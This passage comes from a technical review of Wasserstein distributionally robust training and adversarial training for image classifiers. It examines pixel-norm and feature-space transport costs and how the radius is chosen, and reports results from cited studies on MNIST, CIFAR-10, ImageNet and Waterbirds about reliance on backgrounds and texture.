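for every radius $\rho$. The first two terms are the dual bound on the training set, and $\epsilon_n(t)$ covers the difference between the training set and $Q$. The bound is tightest at the radius that the adversary actually used, which is the average cost of the moves from $z_0$ to $\hat z$. The error term shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, but it grows with the complexity of the network, and Sinha and colleagues concede that it may be too large for security-critical use. They left it out when they plotted the certificate. The certificate also assumes that the climb found the true peak, since a lower peak would make the surrogate, and so the bound, too small.

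Their main image classification test trained a small convolutional network on MNIST. They set $\gamma$ to about 0.37, which is 0.04 times the average Euclidean length of an image (9.21). At that value the inner problem was concave for 98% of the training images. Their method, ERM and three versions of pointwise adversarial training all reached at least 99% accuracy on unmodified test images. Under attack, all the adversarial methods beat ERM, and theirs made the fewest errors, including against attacks that limited the largest change in any pixel. When they halved $\gamma$, the inner problem was no longer concave for over 10% of the images, and the methods' results became harder to distinguish. Pointwise training designed for the largest-pixel-change norm did better than their method against large attacks measured in that norm.

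They also trained an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart while an adversary perturbed the pole's state, then tested it and an ordinary agent under different physics. With a pole twice as heavy, the ordinary agent lasted 150 steps on average and the robust agent 334, out of a maximum of 400. With gravity five times as strong, the ordinary agent lasted 190 and the robust agent 399. These changes are real shifts rather than attacks, and the robust agent handled them well. But the state consisted of only two numbers, the pole's angle and its rate of change, while an image has thousands.

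### The pixel norm and the order

A pixel-space cost involves two choices, which Bai and colleagues separated in their 2023 paper. The pixel norm measures the change to one image. The order $p$ determines how the changes to different images add up. If image $i$ moves a distance $d_i$, the adversary must keep

$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n d_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}\le\delta.$$

The squared cost of Sinha and colleagues corresponds to $p=2$, with $\delta=\sqrt\rho$.

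The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) lets the adversary concentrate a change on a few pixels or spread it over many. The ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest change to any one value, so the ℓ∞ cost of changing a bird or its background does not depend on how much of the picture each fills. The guarantee of Sinha and colleagues also does not cover the ℓ∞ cost, because the squared ℓ∞ norm is not strongly convex.

The order $p$ determines how unevenly the adversary can spread the budget. With $p=\infty$, every image has the same limit, as in pointwise training. With a finite $p$, the adversary can move a fraction $(\delta/d)^p$ of the images by a larger distance $d$ and leave the rest unchanged. If $d$ is ten times $\delta$, that fraction is 10% for $p=1$ and 1% for $p=2$. For a small budget, the best attack moves each image by a distance proportional to its gradient norm raised to the power $1/(p-1)$. If one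 image has three times the gradient norm of another, it moves nine times as far when $p=1.5$, three times as far when $p=2$, and about 1.4 times as far when $p=4$.

Shared-budget attacks reduce accuracy under the ℓ2 norm as well as under ℓ∞. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, Bai and colleagues found an average accuracy of 75.78% under pointwise attacks and 61.69% when the images shared the budget.

In their 2025 follow-up, Bai and colleagues trained networks to resist such attacks. A shared budget is hard to use in training because networks are trained on small batches, and the right budget for one batch depends on all the others. They estimated the root-mean-square gradient from a random 10% of the training set, then gave each batch a budget in proportion to its own gradients. They used this method to train five networks that already resisted pointwise attacks, for at most 20 passes through CIFAR-10.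 The budget was 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, about 3% of a pixel's range.

| Extra data and length of original training | Unmodified images | Pointwise attack | Shared-budget attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, 100 passes | 84.92 → 83.71 | 57.05 → 59.99 | 42.99 → 50.53 |
| None, 115 passes | 86.54 → 85.44 | 60.14 → 62.12 | 43.76 → 53.42 |
| External images, 400 passes | 89.48 → 85.93 | 66.44 → 63.39 | 50.99 → 52.14 |
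| 20 million synthetic images, 200 passes | 92.16 → 88.88 | 70.92 → 68.71 | 53.16 → 58.02 |
| 20 million synthetic images, 2,400 passes | 92.44 → 91.45 | 70.62 → 69.19 | 52.14 → 55.93 |

*Accuracy in per cent before and after the additional training of Bai and colleagues.*

Accuracy under the shared-budget attack rose for all five networks, by 1 to 10 percentage points. The three networks that were originally trained with extra data lost some pointwise robustness, which Bai and colleagues attribute to using only the original images for the additional training. They measured the gains with the same kind of 20-step attack they had trained against, so the gains might be smaller under a stronger attack.

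### A background swap in numbers

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose that they run from 0 to 1, and that a new background changes half of them by 0.3 each. The Euclidean distance is then

$$0.3\times\sqrt{75{,}264}\approx 82.$$

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained a widely used set of robust networks with pointwise ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. Spread evenly over the image, a budget of 5 changes each pixel value by only 0.013, or about 3 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Training against even these small changes lowered the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50, a common image network, on unmodified ImageNet images. Accuracy was 75.80% when the network was trained without an adversary, 70.43% with a budget of 1 and 56.13% with a budget of 5.

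No image can move by 82 under a pointwise budget of 5. A shared budget of 5 with $p=2$ lets the adversary move a fraction $(5/82)^2$ of the images that far, or about 0.4%, which is about 18 of the 4,795 images in the Waterbirds training set. That set already contains 56 waterbirds on land, and a model trained with ERM still relied on the background. With $p=1$ the fraction is about 6%, or some 290 images, so lowering $p$ lets the adversary move many more images that far.

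Matching the even balance of the Waterbirds test set means changing the background in 45% of the training images, which requires a budget of about 55 when $p=2$. This is 11 times the largest budget that Salman and colleagues used.

### When the stored label becomes wrong

Raising the radius to 55 or 82 to allow a background swap would usually also allow the bird to be replaced, because a bird usually fills less of the picture than its background. If a bird covers a tenth of the image and replacing it also changes each value by 0.3, the distance is about 37. Under a squared cost, the budget for swapping one background that fills half the image is enough to replace five such birds.

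Replacing a real object can take an even smaller ℓ2 distance. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, at a distance of 19. Random noise with the same ℓ2 norm was imperceptible. If each replacement required that distance, even a shared budget of 5 could replace the object in 7% of the images.

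The adversary cannot change labels, so an image whose goldfinch it replaces with a pineapple keeps the label "goldfinch". A network that recognises pineapples has a high loss on this image, and training pushes it to classify the pineapple as a goldfinch. The better a network is at recognising the object, the more the adversary can raise the loss by replacing it. A large pixel-space radius therefore discourages the network from using the core feature as well as the shortcut.

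In Colored MNIST, if red digits occupy only the red channel and green digits only the green one, any Euclidean budget large enough to change an image's colour is also large enough to change which digit it shows. Changing the colour of a digit $x$ means removing it from one channel and adding it to the other, which moves the image a distance of $\sqrt2\,\|x\|$. Erasing the digit moves the image only $\|x\|$. Replacing it with a different digit $x'$ of the same colour and norm moves the image $\sqrt{2\|x\|^2-2\,x\cdot x'}$, which is at most $\sqrt2\,\|x\|$ because pixel values are never negative.

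Tramèr and colleagues measured how often this matters on ordinary MNIST. They made small changes meant to turn one digit into another, moving no pixel value by more than 0.4, and asked 40 people to label the results. People agreed on a new label for 37% of the 100 images altered automatically and 88% of the 50 altered by hand. One network was proven to keep an accuracy of at least 87% under any change of that size. It matched the original labels on 96% of the automatically altered images but the human labels on only 63%. On the images altered by hand, it matched the human labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it assumed that the original labels still applied. The certificate of Sinha and colleagues would have the same weakness at a large radius, since their transport cost also holds the labels fixed.

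Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had trained networks to resist such large changes. Their argument applies to any distance, including one measured in a latent space. They call a distance aligned with the task if every image is closer to all the images that share its label than to any image with a different label. Finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because one could then classify any image by its nearest labelled neighbour. A transport cost can still be useful without fully meeting that standard, as long as it assigns a lower cost to replacing the background than to replacing the bird.

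### Choosing the radius

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lists the usual ways to set a radius: deriving it from a statistical bound on sampling error, choosing it by validation, or treating it as a setting that trades robustness against caution. A radius chosen by rule of thumb does not guarantee that the ball contains the true distribution.

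The statistical approach works badly in pixel space. Bai and colleagues cite a general bound on the distance between a sample of $N$ images and its source distribution. The bound shrinks like $N^{-1/m}$, where $m$ is the number of values in an image, so halving it takes $2^m$ times as much data. Even a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Real images occupy only a small part of that space, so the true distance may shrink faster. The slow rate also makes it hard to measure a shift by comparing training and test images directly, because two samples from the same source can be far apart.

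Unlike sampling error, a change of backgrounds does not shrink as the training set grows. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) bounded the excess loss on shifted data by a sum of terms, two of which depend on the radius. One is proportional to the distance from the shifted distribution to the nearest point of the ball, and falls to zero once the ball contains the shifted distribution. The other accounts for the loss added by caution, and rises with the radius. If the size of the shift is known but its direction is not, they recommend a radius equal to that size.

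Their own one-dimensional example suggests that this can gain little. The robust solution is the same as the ERM solution at every radius below 1, and does not depend on the data at any radius of 1 or more. The sum of the two terms is never less than the corresponding term for ERM. Robust training helped in their simulated inventory problems, but they did not test it on images. They also acknowledge that a decision-maker may not know the size of the shift. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) instead predicts both the centre and the radius from data, for choosing investment portfolios.

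Li and colleagues also consider a shift whose direction is known. A ball with an ordinary norm still includes shifts of the same distance in every other direction, and protecting against them further reduces performance. They compare using such a ball with robust satisficing, a method that fixes an acceptable loss and then limits how quickly the loss can grow as the data shift. Robust satisficing can do better when the assumed shift is much too small. With a Wasserstein ball, one uses knowledge of the direction by changing the transport cost.

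## Whether pixel-space robustness reduces reliance on shortcuts

Pixel-space training uses budgets too small to replace a background, but it can still change which features a network uses. Image classifiers trained this way tend to rely more on backgrounds and less on texture than ordinary networks do.

Nearly all the evidence comes from pointwise adversarial training. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared 204 classifiers trained on ImageNet, but left out distributionally robust models because they knew of none trained on that dataset. Most of the argument for Wasserstein balls therefore has to come from theory. Pointwise adversarial training and Wasserstein robust training are easiest to compare in linear regression.

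### A linear model that does not need the shortcut

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) studies a linear model with Gaussian data in which the label depends only on the core features and noise. The shortcut features correlate with the core features but add no information about the label, so ERM with unlimited data gives them coefficients of zero.

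They then let an adversary change each input by up to $\varepsilon$ in some norm. In the worst case, the absolute error on every example grows by $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm, and the mean squared error becomes

$$\mathrm{RMSE}^2+2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_*\,\mathrm{RMSE}+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2.$$

The factor $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.80, appears because the average absolute value of a Gaussian error is 0.80 times its standard deviation.

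With a shared budget of the same size, the formula is identical except that this factor is 1. Under the Euclidean norm, the best coefficients in both cases solve the ridge equation for some $\lambda$. In this setting, pointwise and Wasserstein robust training therefore produce the same models as the budget grows, but at different budgets. The results Moayeri and colleagues proved about shortcuts therefore also apply to Wasserstein training.

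The penalty can give the shortcut features non-zero coefficients even though they add no information. Moayeri and colleagues explain this as a game. If the model uses only the core features, the adversary uses its whole budget to perturb them. The shortcut features are worse predictors, but the adversary leaves them unperturbed, so the model gains by using them too. A model that used only the shortcut features would likewise gain by using the core features. At equilibrium the model uses both, which forces the adversary to split its budget between them.

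### Why the norm matters

Suppose a shortcut $V$ is an exact copy of the core feature $S$ in the training data, and accurate predictions require their coefficients to add up to 1. The table shows the penalty $\|\theta\|_*$ for three ways to do this. In the last column, $V$ instead has three times the scale of $S$, so a coefficient of 1/3 on $V$ is enough.

| Norm that limits the attack | Penalty on the coefficients | $S$ only | Half on each | $V$ only, at three times the scale |
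|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 (sum of changes) | Largest coefficient | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| ℓ2 (Euclidean) | Euclidean length | 1 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| ℓ∞ (largest change) | Sum of coefficients | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

Splitting the weight between the features lowers the penalty under ℓ1 and ℓ2 but leaves it unchanged under ℓ∞, because an ℓ∞ adversary can change every feature by $\varepsilon$ at once. An ℓ∞ penalty increases reliance on a shortcut only if the shortcut has a larger scale than the core features, so that a change of $\varepsilon$ disturbs it proportionally less.

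Moayeri and colleagues checked this with two core features and three shortcut features, measuring the shortcut features' share of the squared coefficients. The share rose with the budget under ℓ1 and ℓ2, but under ℓ∞ it rose only after they scaled up the shortcut features. For large ℓ1 budgets, the share levels off at the proportion of features that are shortcuts, 60% here, because the ℓ1 budget penalizes the largest coefficient, which pushes all the coefficients towards the same size. Under ℓ2, the coefficients approach the direction of $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$. If each shortcut feature has a correlation of 0.55 with each core feature, that direction gives the shortcut features a share of about 36%.

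A shift was simulated by adding random noise to the relation between the shortcut features and the rest of the data. A robust model that could use all the features was always more vulnerable to this shift than a robust model restricted to the core features. Before the shift, either model could have the lower loss.

The theorem assumes that core and shortcut features occupy separate inputs. This is roughly true of a bird and its background, but not of an object's shape and colour, which occupy the same pixels. The theorem also assumes unlimited data.

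### Twenty robust networks and their backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues compared twenty robust ImageNet networks with ordinary networks of the same two sizes, ResNet18 and ResNet50. Salman and colleagues had trained the robust networks with pointwise attacks, one ResNet18 and one ResNet50 at each of five ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

The clearest test uses ImageNet-9, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes and pastes the objects onto new backgrounds. In one version, the background comes from another image of the same class. In the other, it comes from a random image. A network's background gap is the accuracy it loses between the first version and the second, where the background no longer indicates the class.

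Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger background gap than the ordinary network of the same size. The ordinary ResNet50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, while the ResNet50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9%.

On Waterbirds, they compared accuracy on birds with matching and mismatched backgrounds. All ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks had larger accuracy gaps than the ordinary networks. They kept the networks' ImageNet features fixed and trained only a new final layer, without an adversary, so this did not test robust training on Waterbirds. The result shows that robust ImageNet features make it easier for an ordinary classifier to use the background, or harder for it to use the bird.

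A third kind of test adds noise to one region of an image and records how much accuracy falls. On RIVAL10, a dataset with ten classes, the robust networks became less sensitive to the object relative to the background under both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. On Salient ImageNet-1M, which has all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they did so only under ℓ2. Moayeri and colleagues conjecture that scale explains the difference, though they did not measure the scales. With 1,000 classes, they suggest, a small change can make a background resemble one typical of another class, so the background has a small scale and ℓ∞ training does not encourage the network to use it.

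They repeated the tests on a wider network, WideResNet50. The version trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 had a background gap 50% larger than the ordinary version's, but some of the ℓ∞ versions had smaller gaps. Their theory explains how a model under ℓ∞ attack could ignore a shortcut, but not how training reduces the use of one, because the model in the theory starts out using no shortcut.

### When ℓ∞ perturbations help

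*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studies a classifier that does start out using the shortcut. The label is +1 or −1, and one group of inputs carries the core feature while another carries the shortcut. Each group forms two Gaussian clusters, centred at $+\mu$ and $-\mu$. The core feature always falls in the cluster that matches the label, and the shortcut does so with probability $\zeta$, the degree of bias. This is 0.5 when the shortcut carries no information and 0.95 in data as skewed as Waterbirds.

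The other important quantity is feature separability, $m=\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, which compares the distance between the clusters with their spread. A feature with a larger $m$ makes the classes easier to tell apart. Wang and colleagues write $m_1$ for the core feature and $m_2$ for the shortcut.

Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes whenever the model does. They replaced it with a two-stage proxy:

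1. Fit a linear classifier to the clean data.
2. Move every training example by a fixed budget in the direction that most reduces this classifier's margin, then fit a second classifier to the moved data.

The two classifiers were compared on balanced test data, where $\zeta=0.5$. Each cluster had unit variance, and the cluster means ranged from 0.5 to 3. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.01, and the ℓ2 budget was multiplied by the square root of the number of inputs to make the attacks comparable.

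Wang and colleagues found that, with moderate bias, training with ℓ∞ perturbations raised accuracy on balanced data over a wide range of feature separabilities. With severe bias, it still raised accuracy if the core feature was easier to classify than the shortcut. They found no such consistent gains with ℓ2 perturbations. Both kinds of perturbation could lower accuracy when the bias was severe and the shortcut was easier to classify.

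The reason is easiest to see when each feature is a single number and both classifiers are fit by least squares. A feature's weight is then proportional to its average agreement with the label, divided by its variance within a class. The average is $\mu_1$ for the core feature but only $(2\zeta-1)\mu_2$ for the shortcut, because the examples where the shortcut is wrong cancel some of those where it is right. An ℓ∞ attack subtracts the same amount from both averages, so it removes a larger proportion of the smaller one. The shortcut therefore loses proportionally more when $\mu_2$ is less than $2\mu_1$ at $\zeta=0.75$, or less than about $1.1\mu_1$ at $\zeta=0.95$.

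An ℓ2 attack moves each feature in proportion to its weight in the first classifier. The mismatched examples increase the shortcut's variance, so its weight is small relative to its average. The attack therefore removes a larger proportion of the core feature's average than of the shortcut's, so the second classifier relies more on the shortcut.

These effects are small at the budget Wang and colleagues used. With $\mu_1=\mu_2=1$ and $\zeta=0.75$, the ratio of the shortcut's weight to the core feature's weight is 0.286 on clean data. It falls to 0.283 after the ℓ∞ attack and rises to 0.287 after the ℓ2 attack.

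The experiments used synthetic Gaussian data with two inputs. Adversarial training that recomputed the attack at every step gave the same pattern as the proxy. The experiments did not include images, because nobody has a good way to measure how separable a background or a bird is in real photographs. The results make the smaller gaps of some ℓ∞ WideResNets less surprising, but don't establish what caused them.

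### One limit, two starting points

Under the Euclidean norm, robust training can also increase or reduce shortcut use, depending on the ERM solution, because the isotropic penalty pulls the coefficients from that solution towards the direction of $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$.

In the earlier two-feature example, where the shortcut is the better predictor, the ratio of the shortcut's coefficient to the core feature's falls from 4 towards 1 as the penalty grows. If the noise variances of the two features are swapped, the core feature becomes the better predictor, and the ratio rises from 0.25 towards 1 as the penalty grows.

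| $\sqrt\rho$ | Ratio, better shortcut | Error after reversal | Ratio, better core feature | Error after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 4.00 | 2.39 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 3.39 | 2.20 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 2.09 | 1.64 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| 1.0 | 1.36 | 1.20 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

*The ratio is the coefficient of the shortcut divided by that of the core feature. Errors are mean squared errors after the shortcut's relation to the label reverses. The cost is isotropic.*

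The same training reduces the damage from a reversed shortcut in one case and increases it in the other. Part of that increase occurs because the core coefficient shrinks, which would raise the error even if the model ignored the shortcut.

In the linear model of Moayeri and colleagues, ERM gives the shortcut no weight, so a Euclidean penalty can only increase that weight. ImageNet backgrounds seem to be close to this case. The ordinary ResNet50 kept about 90% of its accuracy when the backgrounds were randomized, so it relied mostly on the objects. Colored MNIST is the opposite case, because colour predicts the training labels better than digit shape does. An isotropic penalty should reduce reliance on colour, though perhaps not enough to improve accuracy when the correlation between colour and label is reversed at test time.

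### Natural shifts and corruptions

Background swaps are artificial, so Moayeri and colleagues also compared the networks on two broader benchmarks. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and other corruptions to ImageNet photographs, which damages both object and background but leaves the correlation between them intact. ObjectNet consists of photographs people took of household objects in their homes, with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was roughly the same fraction of ImageNet accuracy for all the networks. On ObjectNet the fraction was lower for the robust networks, which Moayeri and colleagues attribute to greater reliance on shortcuts.

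Robust networks are less accurate on ImageNet, and dividing by ImageNet accuracy doesn't fully correct for this. Taori and colleagues found that ordinary networks' ObjectNet accuracy closely tracks their ImageNet accuracy, but less accurate networks keep a smaller fraction of their ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet. They therefore measure effective robustness, which is a network's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy this trend predicts for an ordinary network with the same ImageNet accuracy. They also report relative robustness, the unadjusted change in accuracy on shifted data that a training method produces.

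In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested 55 ImageNet models, including several that they had trained against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255. Their robust ResNet101 had an accuracy of 70.4% on ImageNet and 11.8% on ObjectNet. VGG16, an older network trained without an adversary, had 71.4% and 12.5%. Among stronger networks a small difference remains: a robust ConvNext-L had 78.1% and 17.7%, against 78.2% and 20.0% for an ordinary ResNet152. On this rough comparison, most of the fall on ObjectNet accompanies lower accuracy in general. ImageNet-9 is better evidence about backgrounds, because it compares two versions of the same test that differ only in their backgrounds.

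| Network | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C score | ImageNet-R | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 75.9 → 66.1 | 17.9 → 9.1 | 23.3 → 15.3 | 35.4 → 40.3 | 7.4 → 13.2 |
| ConvNext-L | 84.3 → 78.1 | 27.1 → 17.7 | 55.4 → 40.7 | 53.5 → 59.4 | 23.9 → 25.2 |
| ViT-B | 75.8 → 73.4 | 13.2 → 12.7 | 34.3 → 36.6 | 32.8 → 50.7 | 10.9 → 22.2 |

*Results of Liu and colleagues for ordinary and adversarial training, in per cent. The ImageNet-C score is 100 minus the error relative to an early network, AlexNet; the other columns are accuracies.*

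All three networks lost accuracy on ObjectNet. They gained accuracy on ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons, paintings and toys, and on Stylized-ImageNet, where artistic filters replace the original textures. ViT-B, a transformer, made large gains, but from a weak baseline. With ordinary pre-training on a larger dataset, the same architecture reached 56.8% on ImageNet-R and 27.4% on ObjectNet, well above the adversarially trained version.

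Taori and colleagues found the clearest benefit of pixel-space robustness on video. They compared a network's accuracy on single frames with its accuracy on the worst of the neighbouring frames, which look almost the same to a person. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points on one video dataset and 4.9 on the other. But their relative robustness was negative. Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of ResNet50 networks on the worst frames by 8.5 points on the first dataset and 0.7 points on the second.

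Neighbouring frames differ by small changes in pixels, the kind of change the networks had trained against. The benefit mostly disappeared on new test sets collected from different sources. Across models, effective robustness to pixel attacks had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected copy of the ImageNet test set. ImageNet-R was again an exception. One adversarially trained network with an added denoising step had an effective robustness of 22.7 points there and a relative robustness of 5.7.

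More recent results on larger models are consistent with these findings. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested versions of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions, on classification, segmentation and visual question answering under natural variation. The version fine-tuned to resist pixel attacks did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases.

### Texture is a different kind of shortcut

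Less reliance on texture plausibly explains the gains on ImageNet-R and Stylized-ImageNet. Ordinary ImageNet networks recognise many objects by their surface patterns, which help little with a cartoon. Researchers measure this reliance using images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a bear with the surface of a clock. A network's shape bias is the proportion of its correct answers that name the shape rather than the texture. People have an average shape bias of 0.96.

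*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) measured shape bias in 48 ResNet50 networks, including the robust ones that Moayeri and colleagues had tested. Shape bias rose from 0.21 with no adversary in training to 0.69 at an ℓ2 budget of 5 and 0.72 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The network with the ℓ2 budget of 5, the same one that lost 18.9% of its accuracy on random backgrounds, relied much less on texture than an ordinary ResNet50 but about twice as much on the background.

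The difference in pixel-space cost between textures and backgrounds may explain why. An adversary can disturb the fine detail of a texture with small changes to many pixels, while replacing a background takes far more than any budget used in training. Gavrikov and Keuper also found that the robust networks kept more of their accuracy when a filter removed fine detail from the images. The fraction kept rose from 0.62 to 0.78 as the ℓ2 budget went from 0 to 5. An isotropic cost in pixel space therefore discourages some shortcuts, namely those that a small pixel change can disrupt.

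Networks with more shape bias were not always more accurate on unfamiliar images. On ImageNet-R, the accuracy of the ℓ2 networks rose from 35.8% without an adversary to 39.0% at a budget of 1, then fell to 33.1% at a budget of 5. Across all 48 networks, shape bias did not predict how well a network generalised overall. A high shape-bias score also does not mean that a network has learned a human-like notion of shape. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that the individual units inside robust networks mostly detect simple low-level features, with no strong bias towards either shape or texture.

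Moayeri and colleagues also tested a shortcut that takes a large perturbation to remove. They tinted CIFAR-10 images by adding 0.25 to one colour channel, mostly red for five of the classes and green for the other five. Removing the tint from a 32 by 32 image takes an ℓ2 perturbation of about 8, which is 16 times the budget of 0.5 that Bai and colleagues used in their ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10. Networks trained without an adversary resisted attacks better when the tint predicted the class more reliably. The tint improved accuracy up to four times as much under attack as on unattacked images.

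The test images in that experiment had the same correlation between tint and class as the training images, so a developer who measured only accuracy under attack would have seen the shortcut as an improvement. Similarly, when Moayeri and colleagues fine-tuned their robust networks on ImageNet-9, informative backgrounds nearly always raised accuracy under attack by more than they raised accuracy on unmodified images.

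## Measuring distance in the trained network's own features

In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) replaced the pixel-space cost with a distance between features the network computes. They wanted some large pixel changes, such as adding colour to a grey image, to have a low transport cost as long as the meaning stays the same.

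For an image $x$, write $f(x)$ for the output of the last hidden layer, which the final layer turns into class scores. The transport cost is

$$c_\theta\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\tfrac12\,\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2^2+\infty\cdot\mathbf 1\{y\neq y'\}.$$

Volpi and colleagues call the space of these outputs the semantic space because earlier work suggests that distances between the learned representations of high-capacity models usually match differences in visual meaning.

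### The training loop

Their method alternates between training the network and making harder examples for it:

1. Train the network for 100 steps (in the digit experiments) with the ordinary loss on the current dataset.
2. Draw images from the dataset and change the pixels of each by gradient ascent on the loss minus $\gamma$ times the transport cost. The digit experiments used 15 ascent steps.
3. Add the changed images to the dataset with their original labels, and return to step 1.

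After $K$ rounds, the network trains further on the enlarged dataset. The algorithm of Sinha and colleagues trains only on the changed images, while this one keeps the originals too. Step 2 can also draw images that an earlier round changed, so an image can drift further from the original with each round, even if $\gamma$ keeps each move short.

A pixel-space cost does not contain the network's weights, but this one does, which adds a second term to the gradient of the robust surrogate:

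$$\nabla_\theta\phi_\gamma=\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;x^\star)-\gamma\,\nabla_\theta c_\theta(x^\star,x_0),$$

where $x^\star$ is the changed version of $x_0$. Volpi and colleagues use only the first term. Training with the second term as well would push the features of $x_0$ and $x^\star$ apart, which makes the adversary's move more expensive without improving any prediction.

### The adversary's move in feature space

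Suppose that every possible feature vector is reachable, meaning that some image produces it. The adversary can then choose the feature vector $z$ directly, and the surrogate becomes

$$\phi_\gamma=\sup_z\Big\{\ell(z,y_0)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|z-z_0\|_2^2\Big\},\qquad z_0=f(x_0).$$

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features at $z_0$, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. For a short move $\Delta$, the adversary maximises

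$$g^\top\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\Delta\|_2^2.$$

If $\gamma$ exceeds the largest curvature in $H$, setting the derivative to zero gives the best move,

$$\Delta^\star=(\gamma I-H)^{-1}g.$$

This is a regularised Newton step. Newton's method moves to the point where a quadratic approximation has zero gradient, and the $\gamma I$ term shortens the step. Volpi and colleagues proved that the true worst-case point is close to the one this step reaches when $\gamma$ is large and the loss is smooth.

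The move adds $\tfrac12 g^\top(\gamma I-H)^{-1}g$ to the surrogate, which for large $\gamma$ is approximately

$$\phi_\gamma\approx\ell+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\|g\|_2^2.$$

The constant is easy to check if we ignore the curvature. A move of length $t$ along the gradient raises the loss by $t\|g\|$ and carries a penalty of $\gamma t^2/2$. The increase in loss minus the penalty is largest at $t = \|g\|/\gamma$, where the loss rises by $\|g\|^2/\gamma$ and the penalty is half that, leaving a net gain of $\|g\|^2/(2\gamma)$.

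Volpi and colleagues print $1/\gamma$ instead of $1/(2\gamma)$. The proof in their appendix gives the bounds $\|g\|^2/(2(\gamma+L))$ and $\|g\|^2/(2(\gamma-L))$, where $L$ bounds the curvature, but the theorem omits the 2. This makes the theorem's upper bound looser than necessary, though still true, and its lower bound false whenever $\gamma$ is greater than $3L$ and the gradient is not zero. The experiments do not depend on this constant, because the algorithm searches for hard images by gradient ascent without using the formula.

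For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{2\gamma}\Big\|w_y-\sum_j p_j w_j\Big\|_2^2,$$

where $w_j$ is the final layer's weight vector for class $j$ and $p_j$ is the predicted probability of that class. Ridge regression pulls weights towards zero, while this penalty pulls the probability-weighted average of the weight vectors towards the vector of the true class.

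With two classes, the penalty is $(1-p_y)^2\|w_1-w_2\|^2/(2\gamma)$. For the same weights, it is 2,500 times smaller for an image that the network classifies with 99% confidence than for one at 50%. Like the gradient penalty in pixel space, it therefore has little effect on training images that the network already fits.

### Digits and driving scenes

Volpi and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested it on four other digit datasets. SVHN has photographs of house numbers, MNIST-M puts MNIST digits on patches of colour photographs, SYN has computer-generated digits, and USPS has scanned digits from the US Postal Service.

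| Training | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN | USPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.3 | 54.8 | 40.6 | 78.9 |
| $\gamma=1$, one round | 28.4 | 55.7 | 41.8 | 77.8 |
| $\gamma=1$, four rounds | 33.5 | 58.4 | 44.1 | 76.8 |
| $\gamma=10^{-6}$, four rounds | 32.8 | 58.8 | 44.3 | 78.4 |
| $\gamma=10^{4}$, four rounds | 34.0 | 57.9 | 44.3 | 78.1 |

*Accuracy in per cent, from the appendix of Volpi and colleagues.*

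Four rounds improved accuracy by about 3 to 6 percentage points on the first three datasets and slightly reduced it on USPS. Volpi and colleagues attribute the USPS result to the dataset's similarity to MNIST, since the method prepares the network for images unlike the training set. They also trained seven networks with different values of $\gamma$ and used whichever was most confident about each test image. This ensemble outperformed single networks on the three harder datasets but not on USPS.

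Changing $\gamma$ by a factor of ten billion made almost no difference. Volpi and colleagues count this as an advantage, since nobody can tune $\gamma$ for an unknown dataset. But $\gamma$ is supposed to control how far the adversary can move, so the result suggests that something else limited the movement. At $\gamma=10^{-6}$, the transport cost is negligible, and the adversary is probably limited by the 15 ascent steps. At $\gamma=10^4$, the penalty is very steep, so ascent steps of a fixed size can overshoot.

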